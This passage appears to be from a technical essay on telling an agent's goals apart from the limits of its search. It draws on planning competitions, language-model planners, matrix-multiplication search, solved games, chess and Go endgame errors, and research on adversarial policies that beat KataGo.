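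Some newer work takes the reward as known and infers only the planner's limits, but even this can be hard. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to notice or overlook certain obstacles, and tried to recover these tendencies from 125 drives each. A bias about traffic cones was easier to identify than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that the drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias had little effect on how they drove.

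The choice of task matters too. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated planners that looked one, two or three steps ahead through a branching tree of rewards. With a two-level tree, the three kinds of planner behaved alike, and exact inference identified the right one a third of the time, no better than chance. With a five-level tree, it was right every time in one test and 69 per cent of the time in another. A six-level tree did worse in the first test and slightly better in the second, so no single tree was best.

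Other recent methods still require researchers to choose a planner before inferring anything. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot system that can infer open-ended goals, written as short programs, by assuming a limited planner. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the assumption that the planner is noisily optimal.

An observer may not know the agent's model of the world either, such as whether the van's map shows a bridge as closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this uncertainty as a further source of ambiguity and examines the range of actions an AI might take when its behaviour only partly reveals its model.

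### Where the utility function ends in a chess program

The van's 35-minute limit could be part of its goal or a result of its search. The two are also hard to tell apart in chess programs, even for someone who can read all their code.

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions where its search stops with an evaluation function, such as a count of the pieces in which a queen is worth 9 and a pawn 1. Suppose its queen can take a defended pawn. If the program searches only its own move, the capture scores 1, but if it also searches the reply, the capture scores 1 − 9 = −8 because the opponent takes the queen.

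Programs also save time by pruning, which means leaving out some branches of the search. Some pruning rules leave out only branches that can't affect the choice of move. Others drop replies that look unpromising. If such a rule drops the recapture, the score goes back up to 1 (assuming no other reply wins anything), and the program may give away its queen. Whether that was a mistake depends on what counts as the utility function:

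| Utility function | What belongs to the search | Was losing the queen a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | Piece count, depth and pruning | Yes, if it made the result worse |
| Piece count after one move by each side | Pruning | Yes, if another move kept the count higher |
| The score that the program computed | Picking the highest score | No, and no move ever could be |

The last row is the greedy pair again, with the program's own scores as the rewards.

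The result of the game has the best claim to being a typical chess program's goal. When the program's search reaches checkmate, it uses the actual result instead of the piece count, and if it could search every line to the end, it would never need the piece count. This suggests a general test for goals, which is to ask what would still determine the choice if computation were unlimited.

The test is less helpful for tasks without an end. A program that manages a warehouse might always look a week ahead and then score the stock on the shelves. More computation within that week wouldn't replace the score with a final result, because the task has none. The score could be a stand-in for future profit or the thing the owner wanted, and the code may be the same in both cases, so somebody would have to ask the owner which it was.

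### When the two can be separated

A designer can usually separate the goal from the search, because the goal is in the problem description and the search settings are in the planner. The designer can change one and hold the other fixed, which is how researchers measured the biases of A\* and beam search.

A user who can't read the code but can set the goal has more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees the result of only one reward function. The user can ask the van's program for the fastest route, then the cheapest, then the one with the fewest left turns. If the van takes the bridge every time, though other roads are clearly better, the planner begins to look indifferent. But this inference assumes that the program adopts whatever goal it receives.

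When only behaviour can be observed, telling goals apart from algorithmic biases depends on assumptions about the planner, the goal or both. This is usually the case with people, and may also be the case with trained neural networks, which can learn to search without having any part labelled as the goal.

A dispatcher who only wants to know which way the van will turn doesn't need to separate goals from algorithmic biases, because all five explanations predict the same turns. Their predictions differ when someone changes the planner. If the dispatcher installs a version that compares every road before choosing, the true explanation predicts that the van will switch to the ring road, while the greedy one predicts that it will keep taking the bridge.

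## What automated planners and language models find in practice

The International Planning Competition is close to the experiment needed to answer this question. Every planner works on the same problems under the same limits, so any differences between their plans must come from the planners themselves.

### Why the competition has separate tracks

In the first three International Planning Competitions, all planners entered a single contest. Since 2004 there have been separate tracks for optimal planners, which guarantee that no better plan exists, and for satisficing planners, which give no such guarantee. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) also describes an "agile" track, added in 2014, in which only speed counts.

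The tracks are separate because proving that a plan is optimal can take far more work than finding it, as it did on the Gripper problems. A\* is therefore a very inefficient way to find just any plan, as *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) points out. In a single ranking by speed, an optimal planner would lose to a satisficing planner that returned the same plan without a proof.

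An optimal planner scores one point for each task it solves optimally within 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. A satisficing planner has the same limits but scores C\*/C points per task, where C is the cost of the cheapest plan it found and C\* is the cost of a reference plan. If the reference plan costs 20 and the planner's best plan costs 25, the score is 0.8. An unsolved task scores 0.

Taitler and colleagues had optimal reference plans for most tasks. For most of the others, the reference was at least as good as any entrant's plan, but for a few they had to use the best plan an entrant produced. A score of 1 on those few tasks doesn't show that the plan was optimal.

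### How good the plans were in 2023

The 2023 competition is the latest with published results for classical planning, the basic kind, in which the starting state is fully known and each action's effects are certain. Each track had 140 tasks, 20 from each of seven new domains (families of similar problems). One domain involved fitting quantum circuits onto real hardware, and several were puzzles.

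*International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023), the organisers' slides, reports that Ragnarok, the winner of the optimal track, solved 77 tasks. A baseline planner that searched without a heuristic solved 50 and beat half of the 22 entrants. Eleven entrants had little or no support for actions whose effects depend on the current state, which the Rubik's Cube tasks required, but without those tasks the baseline would still have beaten the same half of the entrants. A heuristic takes time to compute, and on these tasks that time often seems to have been poorly used.

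Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track with 71.86 points out of a possible 140. It would be wrong to conclude that its plans were twice as expensive as necessary, because the total also includes zeros for unsolved tasks. The two can be separated for the runner-up, Fast Downward Stone Soup, because Büchner, Christen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023*, give the number of tasks it solved in each domain. Dividing its score by that number gives the average quality of the plans it did find:

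| Domain | Tasks solved, out of 20 | Score | Average C\*/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slitherlink (a logic puzzle) | 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Recharging Robots | 14 | 13.80 | 0.99 |
| Quantum circuits | 20 | 19.49 | 0.97 |
| Folding (a simplified protein problem) | 10 | 8.95 | 0.90 |
| Ricochet Robots (a board game) | 11 | 8.51 | 0.77 |
| Rubik's Cube | 20 | 14.13 | 0.71 |
| Labyrinth | 0 | 0.00 | none found |
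| All | 81 | 70.88 | 0.88 |

Stone Soup missed about 69 points, 59 on tasks where it found no plan and only about 10 on tasks where its plan was worse than the reference plan. In 16 of the 20 Labyrinth tasks, it ran out of memory before the search began, while listing every concrete action the problem allows.

When it found a plan, the quality depended heavily on the domain. The quantum-circuit plans were within a few per cent of the reference, though no entrant in the optimal track solved more than 14 of that domain's 20 tasks. Its average score of 0.71 for Rubik's Cube corresponds to plans about 40 per cent longer than the reference. Its score for Slitherlink was perfect, but every valid plan in that domain is optimal, because each puzzle has only one solution and the plans differ only in the order in which they draw it.

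### Changing only the search

After the competition, Corrêa, Francès and colleagues (2023), in *Scorpion Maidu*, ran one of the search algorithms from their winning planner alone for 30 minutes on each of the competition's public tasks. They compared it with LAMA, a 2008 planner (updated in 2011) that the organisers had used as a baseline. The algorithm is a greedy search that also favours states containing a fact, or pair of facts, that is new to the search. It resets its record of these facts and pairs each time it makes progress.

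The new search solved 84 tasks and LAMA solved 80. But LAMA's best plan had a lower total action cost on 51 tasks, and the new search's plan had a lower one on only 5. One reason is that the new search returned a single plan, while the comparison used the best of the plans LAMA had found. Both planners had the same goals, models and time limit, so knowing only those would not have been enough to predict which plan each would return. Which planner is better depends on whether the user needs a plan with a low action cost or just any plan.

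For *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) repaired 29 satisficing planners from across the competition's history, 1998 to 2023, and ran them on modern computers, on tasks from 42 domains. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks and the best from 2023 solved 953. All the planners had the same hardware and limits, so faster computers can't explain the improvement.

New planners didn't simply replace old ones, however. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in a domain called Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. A planner from 2002 solved roughly twice as many satellite tasks as recent planners did. Each search algorithm seems to suit some kinds of problem and not others, even though all of these planners accept the same input language. (Lequen and colleagues counted solved tasks only, since many early planners weren't built to optimise plan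 quality. Their results therefore say little about whether plans have got closer to the optimum.)

### Rubik's Cube

Stone Soup solved all 20 cubes in the satisficing track but only 9 of 20 in the optimal track, where the best entrant solved 11. The two tracks may have used different cubes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they fit what people who write specialized cube solvers have known for decades: a fairly short solution is easy to find, but the shortest is much harder to find.

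Herbert Kociemba's two-phase method, from the early 1990s, is a well-known fast way to solve Rubik's Cube. The first phase brings the cube to one of a set of positions that can be solved without quarter turns of four of the six faces. The second phase solves it from there, using only the permitted turns. Both phases can be short while the total is longer than necessary, because the quickest way into the set may lead to a position that is far from solved. If the program keeps running, it shortens the total by trying longer first phases that allow shorter second ones. If someone stops it early, the solution reflects the division into phases.

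DeepCubeA, a program from 2019, solves the Rubik's Cube using a form of weighted A\* with a neural network as its heuristic. It solved every cube in its test set and found a shortest solution for 60.3 per cent of them.

The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In 2010, Tomas Rokicki, Kociemba and two colleagues showed that all of them can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, counting any turn of one face as a move. At least one position was already known to need 20, so the limit can't be lowered. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each. Many sets were mirror images or rotations of others, or were covered by their neighbours, which left about 56 million to solve. Each took roughly 20 seconds, so a single desktop processor would have needed about 35 years to solve them all. Google provided the computers, which finished the work in a few weeks.

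Even this computation didn't find the shortest solution for each position. The program stopped working on a position once it had a solution of at most 20 moves, which made the proof feasible. By the group's figures, a good desktop computer could solve about 3,900 separate positions a second in 20 moves or fewer, but needed almost three seconds to find a shortest solution for one. Finding a shortest solution was therefore about 10,000 times slower.

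For a single cube, a specialised program can find an optimal solution and prove it optimal in three seconds, while general planners given half an hour solved about half of the competition's cubes. The general planners lacked knowledge of the cube, such as large tables of precomputed distances and ways to exploit its symmetries.

### Language models as planners

A language model given a planning problem in PDDL writes out a plan, usually after a long stretch of reasoning, instead of running a search algorithm that someone wrote for it. Until recently the plan was usually wrong. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably solve even simple problems, and PlanBench, a common test from that period, used Blocks World tasks with at most five blocks.

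*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no access to other software. A separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. They included LAMA, DecStar (winner of the 2023 agile track) and Scorpion Maidu (winner of the 2023 satisficing track).

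A second version of the test replaced every meaningful name, such as the action "drive", with a random string of letters. The problem is logically unchanged, and conventional planners aren't affected.

| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
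| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5, from August 2025, matched LAMA on the ordinary version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, beat every conventional planner in the test. Its lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small given one attempt per task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocks World tasks with disguised names and 35 with ordinary names, which suggests that a difference of a few tasks can be luck.

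The totals also don't show the large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. LAMA solved 34 of the planetary-rover tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The language models did best in domains where the same short pattern of actions repeats many times.

The disguised version has the same goal and model of the world as the original, so a planner whose answers depended only on those would do equally well on both. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6 per cent fewer, so the names affect what the models find. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised version, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of words).

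Recognising the disguised domains can't be the main reason the model's loss was so small. Its reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of them from their structure, including Blocks World, so it could have used what it remembered about them from training. It never recognised the other four, yet it lost seven tasks overall in each group.

### How long the models' plans are

All of these figures count valid plans of any length. Corrêa and colleagues chose satisficing planning because language models can't guarantee optimal plans, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the shortest plan is required. They report the lengths of the models' plans but don't compare them with the optimum.

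GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a task in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. LAMA solved all 45 of the lift tasks, and its longest plan had 1,438 steps. LAMA's plan for the same task was therefore at least 291 steps shorter, which means GPT-5's plan was at least 20 per cent longer than necessary. LAMA's plan may not have been the shortest possible either. This is a single case, and probably an extreme one, since GPT-5's plan was by far the longest from any model.

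The reasoning of the Gemini models helps explain why such plans are long. In Blocks World, they often used the old method of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. If ten blocks already form the right tower and one loose block has to go on top, the shortest plan is a single move. The method takes 19 moves: nine to dismantle the tower, nine to rebuild it and one to place the last block. A model that uses a known method guaranteed to work can reach the goal without searching for a shorter plan, so its plan follows the steps of that method.

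The language models and the conventional planners also had unequal compute budgets. The conventional planners typically took seconds on one core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. The results show that language models can now plan as well as good general planners, but they use far more compute per plan.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the same three researchers used a language model to write heuristics for a search algorithm. For each domain, the model wrote several heuristics as short Python programs. The researchers tested each one in a greedy best-first search on training tasks and kept the best. The chosen heuristics solved many more new tasks than the standard heuristics that work for any domain, even though they ran in a slow Python planner and the standard ones ran in optimised C++.

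In this arrangement the search can't produce an invalid plan, because it builds plans only from permitted actions. The language model affects only which options the search explores first. Greedy search stops at the first plan it finds, so a good heuristic here is one that leads to a plan quickly, though that plan may be longer than necessary.

### One model under two harnesses

On long tasks, language models usually work within a *harness*, software that passes the model information, carries out the actions it chooses and controls which parts of its earlier work it can still see. Corrêa and colleagues used almost no harness; each model read one prompt and had to return a complete plan.

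Suppose a model attempts the same long puzzle under two harnesses. One shows it only its last few moves, and the other also includes a record of everything it has tried. Under the first, the model may keep repeating a failed move.

If the model solves the puzzle only under the second procedure, the difference comes from the procedure around the model, or harness, because the trained model hasn't changed. How well a language model plans therefore depends on the harness, just as a heuristic's performance depends on the search that uses it.

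Such a comparison would be rougher than the one between LAMA and its rival, because a harness can change several things at once. Better notes on earlier moves might improve the language model's understanding of the puzzle's rules as well as its search for a plan. The two runs might also use different amounts of computation.

### Multiplying four-by-four matrices

In all the cases so far, the planner could at least have expressed the best plan, but that may not be true in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices.

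A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Researchers mostly count multiplications, not additions, because the same method works when each entry is a large matrix, in which case multiplying entries takes far longer than adding them. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

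Nobody improved on 49 by a method of this kind for more than 50 years. In 2022, Google DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, a program that treats the problem much like a planning problem. The starting state is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm and subtracts its contribution from the array. The goal is to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned to play this one-player game using a neural network and a tree search.

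AlphaTensor found a recipe for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers it did no better than 49. Its best recipe for 5×5 matrices in the same special arithmetic had 96 multiplications, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published one with 95, which they found using a different search.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. Here the program was itself a search method, which starts from arbitrary numbers and gradually adjusts them until they form a correct recipe. AlphaEvolve found a recipe with 48 multiplications that works for ordinary numbers but uses complex numbers (those involving the square root of −1) along the way. Soon afterwards, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic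 transformed it into one that needs only fractions.

AlphaTensor could not have found the matrix multiplication algorithm that AlphaEvolve found, however long it ran. Its moves for ordinary arithmetic used only whole numbers from −2 to 2, and AlphaEvolve's algorithm requires fractions and complex numbers. The restriction was sensible because a game needs a finite list of moves, but it meant that even a perfect search could have found only the best algorithm within that limit.

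The answer also depends on what counts as a recipe. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so the method can't be applied to blocks as Strassen's can.

For 2×2 matrices, mathematicians have proved that seven multiplications are the minimum. For 4×4 matrices, Markus Bläser proved that any recipe that works on blocks needs at least 34. The best known recipes use 48, or 47 in the special arithmetic, and nobody has proved a lower bound that matches them, as was done for the Korean bar tour.

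## What game-playing programs show

Nobody knows how far AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications are from the optimum, because no one has proved a matching lower bound. Games allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare a program's moves with perfect play, which they have worked out for a few whole games and for the endgames of several others.

In a game, the best plan depends on the opponent. The usual definition assumes that each player picks the move with the best result for them, expecting the other to do the same from then on. This rule is called *minimax*, and the result it leads to is the value of the game. Under minimax play, chess must be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but nobody has proved which.

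### Solved games

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) uses "solved" in three senses. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the game. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this value from the starting position. A strong solution covers every position that can arise.

"Checkers Is Solved" (2007) weakly solves the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Computers calculated the value of every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on up to ten, producing a database of 39 trillion positions. A second search worked forwards from the opening until its lines reached the database, examining roughly 10¹⁴ positions. The computers ran for most of the years from 1989 to 2007.

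The forward search could skip most of the game because a strategy needs only one good move for each of the player's turns, along with a reply to every move the opponent might make. If both players have ten options on every turn, there are 10,000 ways to play four turns, two by each side, but one player's strategy has to cover only 100 of them. A proof of a draw needs two such strategies, one for each side.

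*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced a weak solution for Othello, a game with about 10²⁸ positions, showing that it is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa picked 2,587 early positions whose values would together determine the game's result. To prove those values, a modified version of an existing Othello program solved about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares. The search examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, which would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years at the speed he reports. He has published the code and results for others to check.

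A program that relies on a weak solution may not exploit its opponent's mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if one side makes a losing mistake, their stored proof may not show how to win. Takizawa likewise guarantees that his program never loses, but not that it will take advantage of a blunder. A program can therefore play "perfectly" and still only draw against a beginner. For the board game Nine Men's Morris, *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) treats this as a separate problem and looks for the draws that a fallible opponent will find hardest to maintain.

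Even in a solved game, several moves often have the same value, so the choice between them has to depend on something else. When several Othello positions seemed equally good, Takizawa preferred those common in a database of 61,549 recorded games, so the habits of past players influenced which lines he proved to be draws.

Poker is different because the players can't see each other's cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn what a bet means, so the best strategy is partly random. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes was "essentially weakly solved". The optimum in this game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. The program approached an equilibrium by playing against itself and shifting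 towards actions that would have done better. This took 68.5 days on 200 computers, or about 900 years of computing on a single core.

They then calculated that a perfect opponent could win at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand from the result. Their announcement used "essentially" to mean that a lifetime of perfect counter-play could not reveal a flaw this small with 95 per cent confidence. A lifetime here is 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck alone would still shift a player's average result over that many hands by about one thousandth of a big blind, which would hide a smaller flaw.

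### Counting mistakes in chess endings

No one has solved chess, but *tablebases* give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that the right moves in such endings can look highly artificial, which makes them a good test for a program that learned from its own games.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's search uses the two main outputs of its neural network. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the *value* estimates who will win. Haque and colleagues gave Leela every distinct non-trivial position from nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win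 into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct.

They tried an early, weak network and a strong one, each with no search and with 400 simulations (steps of search) per move. Adding up the nine endings gives 20.7 million positions and these totals:

| | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,062,448 (10%) | 47,586 (0.23%) |
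| 400 simulations | 171,949 (0.8%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The best combination made about one mistake per 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. More than half of the 714 mistakes came from the ending in which each side has a king and a pawn.

Without search, the strong network erred most often at solution lengths that few positions share, perhaps because similar positions had seldom come up in its training games. For queen against rook, where Haque and colleagues broke down the results by length, search removed every error in positions where the result was settled within a few moves but left some errors in longer ones.

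Four hundred simulations is a small search, but *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes that many as enough for Leela to play at a superhuman level. The positions were also very simple by chess standards. Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that some five-piece endings were far too hard for even the strongest available network with a deep search.

Husna and Müller ran a similar test in Go, where players place stones on a grid to surround territory. They tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. On 22 hard problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58 per cent of the time without search and 74 per cent with 100 simulations. In an easier set, KataGo played out won positions against the exact solver and kept the win in 90.8 per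 cent of them. It did worst when several areas were worth nearly the same amount. In one of the hard problems, it hadn't found the only winning move after more than 200,000 simulations.

A program's strength against other players is a poor guide to how close it is to perfect play. Husna and Müller give the example of Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, where people had assumed that the two top programs were almost perfect. When John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game, it turned out that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82 and 87 per cent of the time.

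### What lies past the last move searched

Some of these mistakes follow from how a program searches. A traditional chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and applies minimax to the scores.

Suppose a program's bishop, worth 3 points, is trapped, and the opponent will take it next turn. The program can make a quiet move and lose the bishop, or it can give up a pawn, worth 1 point, with a check to which the only legal reply is to capture the pawn. The bishop will still be trapped afterwards.

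| Moves searched (both sides) | Score of quiet move | Score of pawn check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −1 | Pawn check |
| 4 | −3 | −4 | Quiet move |

With two moves of search, the pawn check seems to save the bishop because the bishop's capture now comes after the last move searched, so the program gives up a pawn for nothing. If two such checks are available, searching four moves doesn't help either, since losing two pawns scores −2, which is still better than the score for losing the bishop. The program has to search six moves to find that both pawns would be wasted.

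Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion at correspondence chess, named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s. The usual remedy is to continue the search through captures before scoring a position. This fixes the earlier example, in which a queen takes a defended pawn, because the search now includes the recapture. It doesn't help here because the program moves next after the pawn is captured, and the standard method lets the side to move decline any captures and keep the current score of −1.

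### Traps for a search that samples

*Monte Carlo tree search* has no fixed depth and searches promising lines much more deeply than the rest. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the moves that seem most worth trying until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. The program estimates who will win from there and adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. Early versions made this estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. After many simulations, the program usually plays the move it has sampled most.

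The weakness is in the averages. Suppose a program has two moves. If it plays the steady move, it wins 60 per cent of games whatever the opponent does. If it plays the risky one, the opponent has ten replies, of which nine lose at once and one wins.

Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the tenth reply, so the risky move is worth 0 and the steady one 0.6. A search that looks two moves ahead has to check only ten replies to discover this. Sampling proceeds differently:

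1. The first ten simulations of the risky move try each reply once. Nine are wins, so its average is 0.9, well above 0.6.
2. The program now knows which reply is best for the opponent. Suppose that every later simulation uses it, which is the fastest that the average could fall.
3. After 15 simulations the average is 9/15, or exactly 0.6. After 16 it is 9/16, or about 0.56, and the steady move finally looks better.

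A program that stops earlier plays into the trap. If the opponent has 30 replies and 29 of them are bad, the same arithmetic gives 49 simulations. If the opponent has to find the one correct reply out of ten twice in a row, random play reaches the refutation only once in 100 games, so the risky move starts with an average near 0.99.

Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman called such positions *shallow traps*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises their work as showing that UCT, the most common version of Monte Carlo tree search, tends to misjudge these positions, in which the opponent has a win that a short search can prove. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) adds milder "soft traps", which it found to be pervasive even in grandmaster games. Such traps could help explain why UCT did so well in Go after doing badly in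 chess. Even with better position scores, UCT still did poorly in chess compared with a shallow minimax search.

With unlimited samples, UCT converges on the optimal move. But in the worst case, the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the game, so the guarantee is of little use to a program with a time limit.

### When the network guides the search

AlphaZero and Leela replace the random games with the network's value and use its policy to decide where to look. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average value so far. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected, in the standard form

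U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant. A move with a low P gets little attention unless the first look at it goes well.

Two kinds of error can follow. A *search error* occurs when the search never properly examines a good move that the program's own evaluation would have favoured. An *evaluation error* occurs when the search examines the move but the network scores it wrongly. The positions that Leela got wrong suggest that evaluation was often the cause. In one, the policy slightly preferred a queen move that only drew, but the value for the winning move was much higher (0.35 against 0.01), and the search corrected the choice after a few simulations. In another, two king moves won and a third only drew. The network gave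 the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the better-rated winning move 0.85, so the search kept returning to the drawing move. It switched only after about 12,000 simulations, by which time the estimates further down the tree had outweighed the initial values.

A wrong value estimate can also lead the search to reject a correct move that the policy prefers. In one position where pushing a pawn won, the network alone chose the push, but the search with up to 1,600 simulations switched to a king move that drew. With 2,700 or more simulations, Leela played the push.

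Longer searches can also fail if they mostly examine the wrong moves. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela had not found after examining 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 per cent followed one capture, and only 7.4 per cent followed the check that begins the solution. The policy had given the check about half the probability it gave the capture.

The most famous case of an unexpected move comes from the March 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts AlphaGo's loss in game four, when it did not anticipate Lee's move 78 and then made an error. DeepMind's researchers said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

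Under the formula for U with c = 1, an untried move with P = 1/10,000 has a bonus of 0.1 after a million simulations through a position, since √N is then 1,000. An untried move with P = 1/10 has the same bonus after one simulation through the position. If other replies look better for the opponent by more than 0.1, the search still hasn't tried the first move after a million simulations.

This explains the surprise but not the whole loss. Once Lee had played the stone, AlphaGo no longer had to predict the move and could spend its entire search on the new position, yet it still answered badly. Either the search missed something deeper in the tree, behind other moves with low probabilities, or the network misjudged the position itself, and a single game can't show which.

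### Beating a superhuman Go program

Lee had to find his move during the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program to look for KataGo's weaknesses over many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

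The first attack beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker.

The second attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped chain of stones, then captures the whole chain. A human player would usually see the danger. KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

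More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only slowly. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans, yet the attacker won 97 per cent of games. The attacker still won 72 per cent, in a sample of only 50 games, when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware. This pattern is consistent with an evaluation error. If the network misjudges the ring in nearly every position that the search reaches, averaging more of those positions gives much the same wrong estimate until some line of play reaches the capture.

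KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This nearly eliminated losses to the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues retrained it and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested networks with more of this training, and then two other defences. These are the main results:

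| KataGo network | Attack | Simulations per move by KataGo | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in 2022 | Ring | None | 100% |
| Strongest in 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Strongest in 2022 | Ring | 1 million | 82% |
| Strongest in 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Ring, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
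| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Its network's input explicitly marks the moves this rule forbids.

The last row comes from a longer defence in which Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. But another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's training compute, used a different ring to win 81 per cent of games against KataGo with 512 simulations. Although people hardly notice the differences between the rings, what KataGo's network learned about one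 apparently didn't carry over well to the next.

The third defence replaced the network with a different type, a vision transformer. The ring attack beat that too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which doesn't exploit the mistake.

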